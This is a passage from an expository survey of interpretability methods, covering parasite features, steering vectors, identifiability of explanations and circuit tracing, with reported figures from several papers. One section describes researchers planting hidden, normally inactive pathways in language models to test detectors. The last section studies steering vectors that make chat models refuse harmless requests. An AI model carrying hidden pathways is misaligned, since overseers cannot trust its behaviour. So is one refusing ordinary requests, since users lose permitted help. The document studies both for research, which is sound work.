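As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to distributed alignment search. It pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that have the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On an artificial task, it also made the learned directions work better on classes outside the training set. But a hidden pathway may still be active when divergence is smaller, and they had no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

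### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the problem that does not require a dormant direction. It arises when one direction separates the inputs, another controls the output, and the search links the two. Both directions may be normal parts of the model's activity.

They use a deliberately absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A competent model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", so it should have no variable that makes the verb depend on the subject's gender.

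Here is how a search can find one anyway. Suppose the activation has a gender coordinate, which is −3 for masculine and +3 for feminine subjects, and a number coordinate, which is −1 for singular subjects. The model chooses the verb from the number coordinate alone and uses the plural when it is positive. We take a masculine base at (−3, −1) and a feminine source at (3, −1), and swap along the direction at 45 degrees to both axes, u = (1, 1)/√2:

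(source − base) · u = (6, 0) · u = 6/√2

h′ = (−3, −1) + (6/√2)u = (−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2)

The number coordinate is now 2, so the model outputs "are". In the opposite direction, a masculine source moves a feminine base from (3, −1) to (0, −4), and the verb stays singular. The network contains no connection between gender and the verb. The swap makes gender appear to control the verb exactly as the rule requires, because it measures a difference in gender and adds half of it to the number coordinate.

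Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear alignment map can always produce such a feature under three conditions:

1. **Steering.** Moving activations far enough along some direction reliably gives one output, and moving them far enough the other way gives the other.
2. **Discrimination.** Some direction cleanly separates the two classes of input.
3. **Sufficient separation.** The two directions are distinct, and activations of the same class lie close together along the discriminating direction, compared with their distance from the point at which the output changes. A swap within a class then leaves the output alone, while a swap between classes can be strong enough to change it.

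The conditions do not require the two directions to have anything to do with each other in the model.

A general linear map can read a difference along one direction and write it along another, amplified as much as necessary, but a rotation must read and write along the same direction without amplifying the difference. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, with stricter assumptions. The classes must lie further apart relative to the normal range of the steering coordinate, and activations within a class must vary little in both directions. The numbers above satisfy these assumptions. If the gender coordinate were only −0.5 or +0.5, the same swap would move the number coordinate from −1 to −0.5, and the verb would stay singular.

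Comparing the absurd rule with the model's ordinary answers would still be enough to reject it. If both sentences have feminine subjects, the swap changes nothing and the model outputs "is", but under the rule it should output "are". The first theorem's proof also seems to assume that the network gives the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes. Parasite features are therefore most worrying when the proposed algorithm is plausible and fits the model's ordinary behaviour.

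### Carrying the one

Sutter and colleagues tested both kinds of case. Their learned maps were slightly more general than rotations, because they rotated the whole activation and then applied an invertible linear map to just two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia-1B, a small open language model, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb in sentences that were not used to learn the maps.

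The plausible case was two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, with the algorithm taken from an interpretability benchmark. The algorithm adds the ones and the tens separately and has a variable for whether to carry a 1. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so putting the variable's value from the second sum into the first should give 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the richer maps found one, and swapping its value gave the predicted answer at least 96.6 percent of the time.

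Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that this variable is a parasite. First, they moved activations to points all over the two-dimensional plane found by the map and recorded the model's answers. The activations for sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of the plane, but moving along the other diagonal was what changed the answer by 10. When they ran the same test on genuine subject-verb agreement, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

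Second, they removed the plane from the activations. Accuracy on ordinary additions was 98.8 percent, compared with 99.1 percent for the intact model and an average of 99.12 percent after removing random planes. A model that relied on the plane for carrying should have made far more mistakes. Sutter and colleagues caution that other components may compensate for the removal, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

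The third and perhaps most persuasive reason is that the method also works for amounts other than 10. The researchers trained new maps to use the presence of a carry to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, and each map worked, again at least 96.6 percent of the time. No sensible procedure for addition changes the result by 7 depending on whether there is a carry, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses a carry variable.

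Llama may still have a carry variable, for instance one it represents non-linearly. How common parasite features are is also unclear. Sutter and colleagues suspect parasite features are pervasive. They created another one in which a sentence's topic, food or entertainment, controlled whether the model judged its sentiment positive. In GPT-2 medium, plain rotations did about as well as the richer maps on the absurd grammar rule. This could mean rotations find parasites in practice too, but the researchers leave the question open.

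Given their results, high interchange intervention accuracy is less informative on its own than it seemed in the work on hierarchical equality. But in that work, Geiger and colleagues could also compare rival algorithms and look inside the subspace they had found.

### An editable register

A better test would show that later computation treats the edited value as the variable. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task for this purpose in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. The model reads a list of moves and reports the resulting state, which is one of four positions plus a hidden bit. The position depends only on which moves occur, while the hidden bit also depends on their order, so two lists with the same moves can end at the same position with opposite bits. The task uses two sets of rules, from the quaternion group Q₈ and the dihedral group D₈, the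 two eight-element groups in which the order of operations matters.

They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write down the state after every move. They then edited the residual stream at the token that states the current hidden bit, but left the text unchanged:

h′ = h + P(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here s is the current state, s̃ is the same state with the hidden bit flipped, and μ is the average activation for a state. P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace, which the paper calls a register.

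If the model uses the register as its record of the state, it should apply the next move to the edited state s̃ instead of the original state s. Shih and colleagues measured how often it did so on examples where the two give different results. Agreement with the edited state was 0.80 for Q₈ and 0.91 for D₈. It was only about 0.02 when they made edits with the same number of dimensions in a random subspace or in directions orthogonal to the register.

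An edit could score well just by making one particular answer more likely, whatever the next move. To rule this out, the researchers kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move. The model's answer changed with the move. The probability it gave to the actual move's result exceeded the probability it gave to the other move's result by 0.57 for Q₈ and 0.68 for D₈.

In another control, they inserted an activation from a real run that had the edited state but continued to a different result. For Q₈, the model's answer matched the result of applying the current move to the edited state in 80 percent of cases, and the other run's result in 20 percent. The model therefore usually took the state from the inserted activation and continued computing from it. The main results also held in Mistral-7B, another open model, with agreement of 0.93 and 0.94.

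This is much stronger evidence than a changed answer, but Shih and colleagues could obtain it only because they knew the rule for the next step. The training also encouraged the model to keep an explicit record of the state. The experiment is an example of a model using a variable, but we don't yet know whether models represent honesty or refusal in a similar way.

### Why function vectors failed the matching test

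Shih and colleagues then asked whether function vectors, which Todd and colleagues had built from the outputs of selected attention heads, work the same way. On the Q₈ task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64.3 percent of new examples, not far below the 80 percent for register edits. But only 5.7 to 13.4 percent of the vector's squared length lay in the register. The vector might still affect the register through later layers, but it did not write to the register directly.

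The main test had Qwen turn present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama translate English words into Spanish. If a function vector restores the task information that a model normally gets from worked examples, then transplanting the model's own activation from a prompt with correct examples into the same layer should have the same effect as the vector. The vector should also still work when it is scaled down to the size of the natural difference between a correct prompt and one with shuffled answers.

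Neither prediction held. In every test, the researchers started from a prompt with shuffled answers and intervened at its last token. As a reference, they transplanted the natural activations at the chosen layer and every later one, which produced the right answer on all 64 prompts for each model. The table shows how much each intervention raised the right answer's lead over the alternative, as a percentage of the rise in the reference test.

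| Intervention at the chosen layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Function vector at full strength | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Function vector at the natural size | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Random vector or other task-related vectors at full strength | 17.5 to 66.5 | −31.6 to 8.5 |

At full strength, the vector was 77 times as large as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama, so it does not recreate the activation that the model normally has at that layer. Todd and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in GPT-J, where averaging the whole residual stream worked far less well than adding up the outputs of ten heads.

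The last row of the table is evidence about the first premise in the argument for causal understanding without mechanisms, that steering is specific to a concept. In Llama, other vectors of the same size had little effect or a harmful one. In Qwen, three task-related alternatives, including the function vector for a different task, worked better than the intended vector. A researcher who tested only the intended vector, or compared it only with a random one, would have overestimated its specificity.

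Shih and colleagues also changed which labels counted as correct answers while keeping the task the same. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse to match. Part of it remained tied to the original words, so the vector doesn't simply push the model toward the correct answer.

The paper includes several caveats. Its experiments cover one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how often function vectors behave like this. The experiments also intervene only at the last token. The model may hold information about the task at other tokens, spread it over several activations, or construct it in later layers. In any of these cases, transplanting one activation would fail even though the model represents the task. The paper uses "unnatural" to describe only the size of the change at that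 layer.

The comparison with the register is also uneven, because the researchers had no known rule they could use to test whether a model was computing from a state of "translating into Spanish". The results are evidence against one account of how function vectors work, but they do not show what the vectors do instead.

### Checking for a used variable

An obvious precaution is to measure how far a patched activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether this works by planting hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

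Distance from natural activations was a poor guide to whether a success was genuine. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranked a success through a planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine one. Two common measures of distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so successes through the planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one.

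A test that looks at later layers worked better. It repeats each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

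Distributed alignment search often found the wrong pathway. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with the more visible kinds of pathway, between 81 and 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. In GPT-2 small, penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5 percent.

Planting pathways in a model does not show how often they occur naturally. In unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring, but the measure detected at most 2.6 percent of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its range, and it ignores pathways through attention. In one suspicious case, the researchers barred the search from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, and about 30 percent of its successes on subject-verb agreement seemed to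 depend on neurons outside their normal range.

Since each check misses something, researchers need several:

| Check | Expected result if the model uses the variable | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model without intervening | Its answers match the algorithm's | The algorithm may fit by coincidence |
| Remove the direction | Performance on the task falls | Other components may compensate |
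| Insert natural values at their natural size | The output changes as predicted | The variable may be spread over several places |
| Try the same map on an absurd variable | The search fails | It takes judgement to choose a fair comparison |
| Keep later neurons in their normal ranges | The effect survives | It misses unusual combinations |
| Change the next operation | The result changes to match | The operation must be known |
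| Trace what writes and reads the direction | Known parts of the circuit do | It requires work on the circuit |

Changing the next operation is the most direct way to tell whether an intervention changes a variable the model uses or only biases the output. This test doesn't require knowing the circuit, so a top-down researcher can use it wherever the algorithm clearly specifies the next step. For broad concepts such as honesty, it is hard to say what that step would be.

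The last check connects a direction to particular parts of the network. Besides the suspect direction in the MLP, Makelov and colleagues found a direction for name position in the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Patching along it made the model prefer the wrong name in 74.8 percent of cases. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction, and it lies close to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. Removing the part that the name movers cannot read weakened the patch only slightly. Using a search guided by the model's output, Makelov and colleagues had found the same signal that Wang and colleagues found by tracing heads.

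Shih and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that read their register. For Q₈, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94 percent of the edit's effect. For D₈, no single component accounted for more than 24 percent, and four connections together accounted for 68.7 percent. Yet one dimension of the register was enough for the full effect in Q₈, and two were enough in D₈. A variable can therefore occupy only a few dimensions even when many parts of the network use it.

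## Is there only one algorithm that fits the network?

A direction can pass every test for representing a variable the model uses, but those tests may not show which algorithm the variable belongs to. In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value. Méloux and colleagues similarly call an explanation of a neural network identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria researchers have set. An explanation may not be identifiable because several circuits produce the same behaviour, several algorithms fit the same network, or several steering vectors have the same effect.

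### Counting explanations in tiny networks

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that a computer could check the candidate explanations one by one. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true if exactly one input is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, so an explanation has to state which gates the network computes and which neurons compute them.

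They first ran every possible part of the network on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 parts, or circuits, that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each circuit as a series of logic gates. For each neuron, they looked for a cut-off that divides its activations into 0s and 1s, and for a gate that produces those values from the values of the neurons before it. They found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

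Next, they started from the algorithm, taking just two ways of computing XOR. They searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate gates with 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 such mappings, with some for each algorithm. Neither search led to a single algorithm or a single location.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts from algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers, which were small enough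 to search, contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

But many of these explanations differ very little. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In all of them, one of the two first-layer neurons computes NAND (true unless both inputs are true) and the other computes NOR (true only if both are false), but which neuron computes which varies. The cut-offs suggest that both neurons' activations fall as more inputs become true, so a low cut-off makes either neuron a NAND gate and a high one makes it a NOR gate. A variable that counts the true inputs would probably describe both neurons better, but the search allowed only variables with two values.

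Other interpretations on the list differ only in situations that never arise on ordinary inputs. For example, NAND is true whenever NOR is true, so on these inputs a later neuron that is active when NAND is true behaves exactly like one that is active when NAND or NOR is true. An interchange intervention could distinguish the two by combining the NAND neuron's value from one input with the NOR neuron's value from another. The figure of 45,543 therefore partly reflects a weak test. But the 159 mappings had already passed interchange interventions, so better testing of this kind would not rule them out.

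### A theorem about unrestricted maps

In these experiments, each variable had to correspond to a group of neurons. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, there is no limit to what fits. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that meets five conditions:

1. One could number all the possible inputs, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts, which are finite strings of tokens.
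2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation would lead the rest of the network to give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
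5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. At a layer that has to hold a variable, Sutter and colleagues start with the activations that inputs ordinarily produce. They give each activation new coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate identifies the activation and therefore the input. This is possible because the inputs can be put in a numbered list, and there are far more real numbers than items on any such list. Each coordinate then determines the variable's value, which can be computed from the input.

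Swapping a coordinate between two inputs now gives a combination that no input ordinarily produces. The map is not yet defined for that combination, so Sutter and colleagues can choose its value. They use the coordinates to compute the algorithm's answer after the same swap, then map the combination to an unused activation from which the rest of the network produces that answer. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists, so every swap succeeds.

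Suppose a network adds three whole numbers, a, b and c. We run it on the base input (1, 2, 3), but take the coordinates for one intermediate variable from the source input (4, 5, 1). If the algorithm computes a + b first, that variable is 9 and the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it computes b + c first, the variable is 6 and the answer should be 1 + 6 = 7. After the swap, the coordinates identify both inputs. One map sends these coordinates to an activation that produces 12, and a different map sends them to one that produces 7. Both algorithms fit perfectly, but only because each map does the addition itself.

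The theorem shows that such maps exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could learn them from a limited number of examples. Some of its conditions may also fail. For example, a language model may be unable to output some tokens whatever its activations are, though Sutter and colleagues think this is rare in practice.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

To test the limits of learned maps, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding layers. They began with the hierarchical equality task, which compares two pairs of objects. With rotations, they confirmed the earlier finding that the variables for the two comparisons become much harder to find in later layers. With the more flexible maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer showed where the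 network holds these variables.

The most flexible maps reached more than 80 percent even in an untrained network with random weights, where chance is about 50 percent.

They found the same in language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the indirect object identification task. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABBA ("Mary and John ... John gave a drink to") or ABAB. Flexible maps gave near-perfect accuracy in untrained models of every size. An untrained model can't do the task, so it violates the fifth condition, and the experiments therefore go further than the theorem. The random layers presumably keep enough information about the sentence for a flexible map to match the algorithm.

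The flexible maps did not make every algorithm fit. On hierarchical equality, an algorithm that only stores the identity of the first object stayed at about 50 percent. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map rather than the algorithm, because the object's identity seems to be present in the activations and a more powerful map might have used it. A failure with maps like these is therefore also hard to interpret.

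### What linear maps may miss

Rotations were much less misleading in the same experiments. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, the rotation's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, and it was close to perfect only at the end of training. But a rotation is a linear map, so it can find only variables that occupy a line, plane or other flat subspace, and there is no obvious reason for a network made of non-linear steps to store everything this way. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss real structure, flexible maps can fit an algorithm that the network does not run, and there is no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be.

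The first risk is more serious if models often store variables non-linearly. In their work on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, but as of August 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation realises a causal variable. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence against linearity is stronger, and their examples include days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. Geiger and colleagues count such features as linear but multi-dimensional. A circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate a plane, so distributed alignment search could still find such a variable if the researcher gave the variable two dimensions.

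Restricting the map to linear functions therefore has some empirical support, but it does not guarantee the right answer. Sutter and colleagues later found parasite features using only linear maps.

### Steering vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a simpler argument about steering. If the push is small, its effect on the model's output scores is approximately linear:

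o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here o(h) is the list of scores that the model computes from the activation h, and the matrix J, called the Jacobian, gives the effect on each score of a small change in each coordinate of h. Now take a direction v₀ that has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and steering with v + v₀ gives the same scores as steering with v. The same is true if we add any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors have one effect.

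In the two-neuron adding network from the discussion of causal abstraction, the output is y = −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂. The direction (0.6, 0.8) represents a + b, and adding it to the activation raises y by 1. Adding (1.4, 0.2) has no effect on y, since −0.28 + 0.28 = 0, so adding the sum of the two directions, (2, 1), also raises y by 1. Steering along (0.6, 0.8) and (2, 1) has exactly the same effect on y, but interchange interventions along them can give different results, because a swap also depends on how activations differ between inputs. For the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 1), a swap along (0.6, 0.8) gives the correct output, 12, but a swap along (2, 1) gives 8.8.

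In a language model, the argument holds only approximately. J changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to leave the output unchanged on all of them. A model also usually has more output scores than dimensions, so there may be no direction that leaves every score unchanged, only directions with negligible effects.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments support the argument less well than they suggest. They steered a Llama and a Qwen model towards five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, and then added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector. This changed classifiers' ratings of the text for each trait by only about an eighth of a standard deviation on average. But the random vector still affected the models' output. When the researchers made it as long as the steering vector and measured the output scores directly, it moved the scores by 54 to 84 percent as much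 as steering had in Llama, and by 85 to 105 percent as much in Qwen.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding a random vector to v moved the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with one. But replacing v moves the activation about 1.4 times as far as adding a vector of the same length, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if all directions mattered equally. The ratios in Qwen, 0.67 to 0.73, are close to that. Only the lower ratios in Llama suggest that some directions matter more than others.

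Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate that 94 percent of the dimensions in Llama's middle layer are inert, because activations hardly vary along them. But a dormant direction, along which activations never vary, can still strongly affect the output. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the ones with no effect.

The algebra is still enough for the main conclusion that a steering vector's effect on behaviour does not show that the concept lies along that vector. Their comparison of extraction methods also supports this. Vectors from the difference in means and from principal component analysis often pointed in very different directions but led to similar ratings. However, two vectors that both had little effect would also produce similar ratings.

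### Ways to narrow the choice

Researchers can reduce the number of explanations that fit in several ways, most commonly by restricting the map. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the model stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they think researchers will have to trade accuracy against the complexity of the map.

The same problem came up earlier with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable off the activations. A powerful probe may itself learn to compute the variable, so high accuracy does not show that the model had computed it. Researchers proposed limiting how much a probe can memorise, reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, or measuring how long a description it needs, but none of these proposals solved the problem.

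Comparing maps of different complexity can still be informative. In the largest Pythia model, a map with eight layers fitted the algorithm at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training, and a rotation came close only at the end. Training evidently made the variable easier to find, which the eight-layer map alone would not have shown. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the tempting conclusion that the model represents the variable linearly. At the very least, it seems sensible to report how well the same kind of map does on an untrained copy of the network.

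Another safeguard is to test the map on new inputs. The map in the proof is effectively a lookup table, so it is useless for inputs it doesn't contain. The learned maps did work on new sentences, but they failed when those sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Tests using only familiar names would have missed this. Generalisation is not sufficient either, since parasite features also worked on new sentences.

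Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it involves one more neuron. In their experiments, sparsity did not single out one explanation. They see more promise in stricter causal abstraction, which would have to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for leaving out any component.

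Finally, one can give up on uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the model does and helps people control it.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, agree that the evidence usually supports a class of explanations rather than just one, but reject a purely pragmatic attitude. Success on a test task carries over to new situations only if the test has ruled out explanations under which the model would pass the test but fail elsewhere. They want researchers to state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they are using, and the explanations those interventions cannot tell apart.

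To match claims to evidence, they use the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sorts causal questions into three rungs. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | One can read refusal off this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
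| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works against new attacks |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on this prompt | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

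Steering gives interventional evidence, the second rung of the causal ladder, that a vector controls refusal or honesty under the tested conditions. Before concluding that the model has a variable for honesty, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the vector also works on other kinds of text, that its effects are specific to honesty, and ideally that interventions on it combine with the model's other computations as a causal abstraction predicts.

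In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Typical examples referred to "the" circuit, or said that a component "encodes" something, after an experiment that patched some activations. Joshi and colleagues had to infer the strength of a claim from wording like this, so the result is evidence of loose wording more than of false findings.

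They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic about claims that concern only activations, because a researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with one activation changed and compare the outputs. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to verify. To find out what the model would have answered if it had been more honest, someone must decide which change in the activations counts as more honesty, and several changes may fit the evidence equally well.

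How precisely researchers need to identify a representation depends on what they want to use it for. Joshi and colleagues think that knowing the subspace that contains a concept may be enough for steering, even if the individual directions within it remain uncertain. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires knowing the individual directions. More varied data can narrow the class of possible representations. For instance, no method can separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the examples, but adding texts in which only one changes makes it possible to separate them.

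### Comparing algorithms without stating them

Researchers may be able to tell whether two networks run the same algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. This avoids having to choose among the many interpretations of a single circuit.

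Their test starts from the circuit that each model uses for a task. The researchers change components outside the circuit, which should leave the algorithm as it was, to produce variants of each model. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If the two models run the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time. If they run different algorithms, it should nearly always be closer. Each round makes this comparison once from the side of each model, and the score after n rounds is

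congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where s is the number of times the model's own variant was closer. The score is 1 if this happens half the time and 0 if it always happens.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose algorithms they knew. They hand-wrote six transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They generated 100 variants of each transformer, all at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

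The next task was indirect object identification, for which earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, though a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

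The results suggest that activations contain enough information to distinguish algorithms that give the same answers. But the method requires a circuit to start from and doesn't identify the shared algorithm. It is also restricted to linear comparisons of activations. Sun and Toneva note that if any alignment were allowed, every circuit would implement every interpretation, making the comparison uninformative.

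### Which claims survive

Non-uniqueness limits what researchers may claim about a mapping, but the mapping can still be useful. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues applies only if the map is unrestricted. Once researchers fix a class of maps, experiments can rule out many algorithms. In the second XOR network, only four of the 56 formulas that Méloux and colleagues tried had a valid mapping. In the original work on hierarchical equality, rotations fitted the algorithm with two comparisons perfectly but fitted the one that stores the first object's identity barely better than chance.

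Researchers can also safely claim whatever all the remaining explanations have in common. The 24 interpretations of one XOR circuit differ on which neuron computes NAND, but in all of them the first layer computes both NAND and NOR. Similarly, several honesty vectors may have equal effects, but each still makes the model's answers more honest.

A successful intervention doesn't rule out other explanations, so a claim to have found "the" circuit, "the" algorithm or "the" direction for honesty is harder to defend than a claim to have found one of several. We don't know how many rivals a typical explanation of a large language model has, because nobody can list them all. Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks and fewer in networks with more tasks. Large language models have more neurons and more tasks, so the two findings point in opposite directions for them.

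If two competing explanations make the same predictions for every input and every intervention, choosing between them matters little in practice. If their predictions match only on the inputs tested so far, researchers can look for an input where they differ and run the model on it.

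## Tracing steering vectors through model components

Steering vectors that have the same effect on a model's answers may produce it in different ways. Checking this requires tracing the vectors through the network. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced vectors that make chat models refuse requests they would normally carry out, using three open models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B). Steering raised the models' refusal rate on a set of harmless requests from at most 1 percent to at least 97 percent.

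### Patching between steered and unsteered runs

Circuit researchers usually patch between runs on two different prompts. Cheng and colleagues gave the model the same text in both runs and added the vector in only one of them. The two runs are identical up to the layer where the vector enters, so every later difference comes from the vector. Refusal also takes a whole reply, whereas the task with Mary and John needs only one name, so the researchers had to score connections over many tokens:

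1. Let the steered model write its reply. In Gemma, 99 refusals of harmless requests gave 9,724 token positions.
2. At each position, run the model on the text so far, with and without the vector, and note which next token each run ranks first. Skip the position if the two agree.
3. Take as the measure m the logit difference between the steered run's token and the unsteered run's token.
4. For each connection between two components, estimate how much m would rise in the unsteered run if this connection alone carried its steered value.
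5. Average the estimates over all positions and replies.

Qwen has 195,865 such connections from the steering layer onwards, too many to patch one at a time. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of a connection from component u to component v using gradients:

score(u → v) = (u_steered − u_unsteered) · (1/10) Σᵢ ∂m/∂v

Here u is the output of the earlier component and v is the input of the later one. The gradient ∂m/∂v measures how much a small change in v affects m. It varies with the strength of the steering vector, so the researchers averaged it over ten strengths, from a tenth of the full strength to all of it. They repeated the procedure with the roles of the two runs reversed and on a second set of prompts, and built a circuit C from the highest-scoring connections.

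To test the circuit, they steered the model but held every connection outside C at its unsteered value:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the fully steered model and ∅ is the unsteered one. About 10 percent of the connections in Gemma, 11 percent in Llama and 8 percent in Qwen were enough to reach 85 percent faithfulness. The remaining connections alone recovered almost nothing.

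The effect of the vector is therefore fairly concentrated. But 8 percent of Qwen's connections is still about 16,100, far too many to read as an algorithm the way one can read the 26 heads in GPT-2 small. Faithfulness here also measures preferences between next tokens while the text of the steered reply stays fixed, so 85 percent faithfulness doesn't mean that the circuit alone would produce 85 percent of the refusals. The researchers appear to have found and tested the circuits on the same prompts, although circuits derived from only one dataset mostly worked too.

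### Dissimilar vectors, similar circuits

Cheng and colleagues made vectors in three ways. The first was the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests. For Gemma and Llama, they also trained one vector to make given replies more likely, and another to make the model prefer one reply to its opposite. The vectors point in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

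The circuits were much more alike. When the researchers compared a smaller circuit for one vector with a larger circuit for another, the larger one contained at least about 90 percent of the smaller one's connections. A high figure is easier to reach when the circuits differ in size, but even the largest circuits in this comparison contained less than 15 percent of all connections, so chance would give an overlap below 15 percent. The circuits were also interchangeable, in that each vector kept most of its effect when the researchers let it act only through a circuit found with another vector. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10 percent of it.

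This is good evidence that the three vectors act through largely the same connections, but weaker evidence that those connections are specific to refusal. A vector for cheerfulness or for French, added at the same layer, would also have to reach the output and might use many of the same connections. Cheng and colleagues did not make this comparison because they tested only refusal, and they accept that some of their findings may be unique to refusal.

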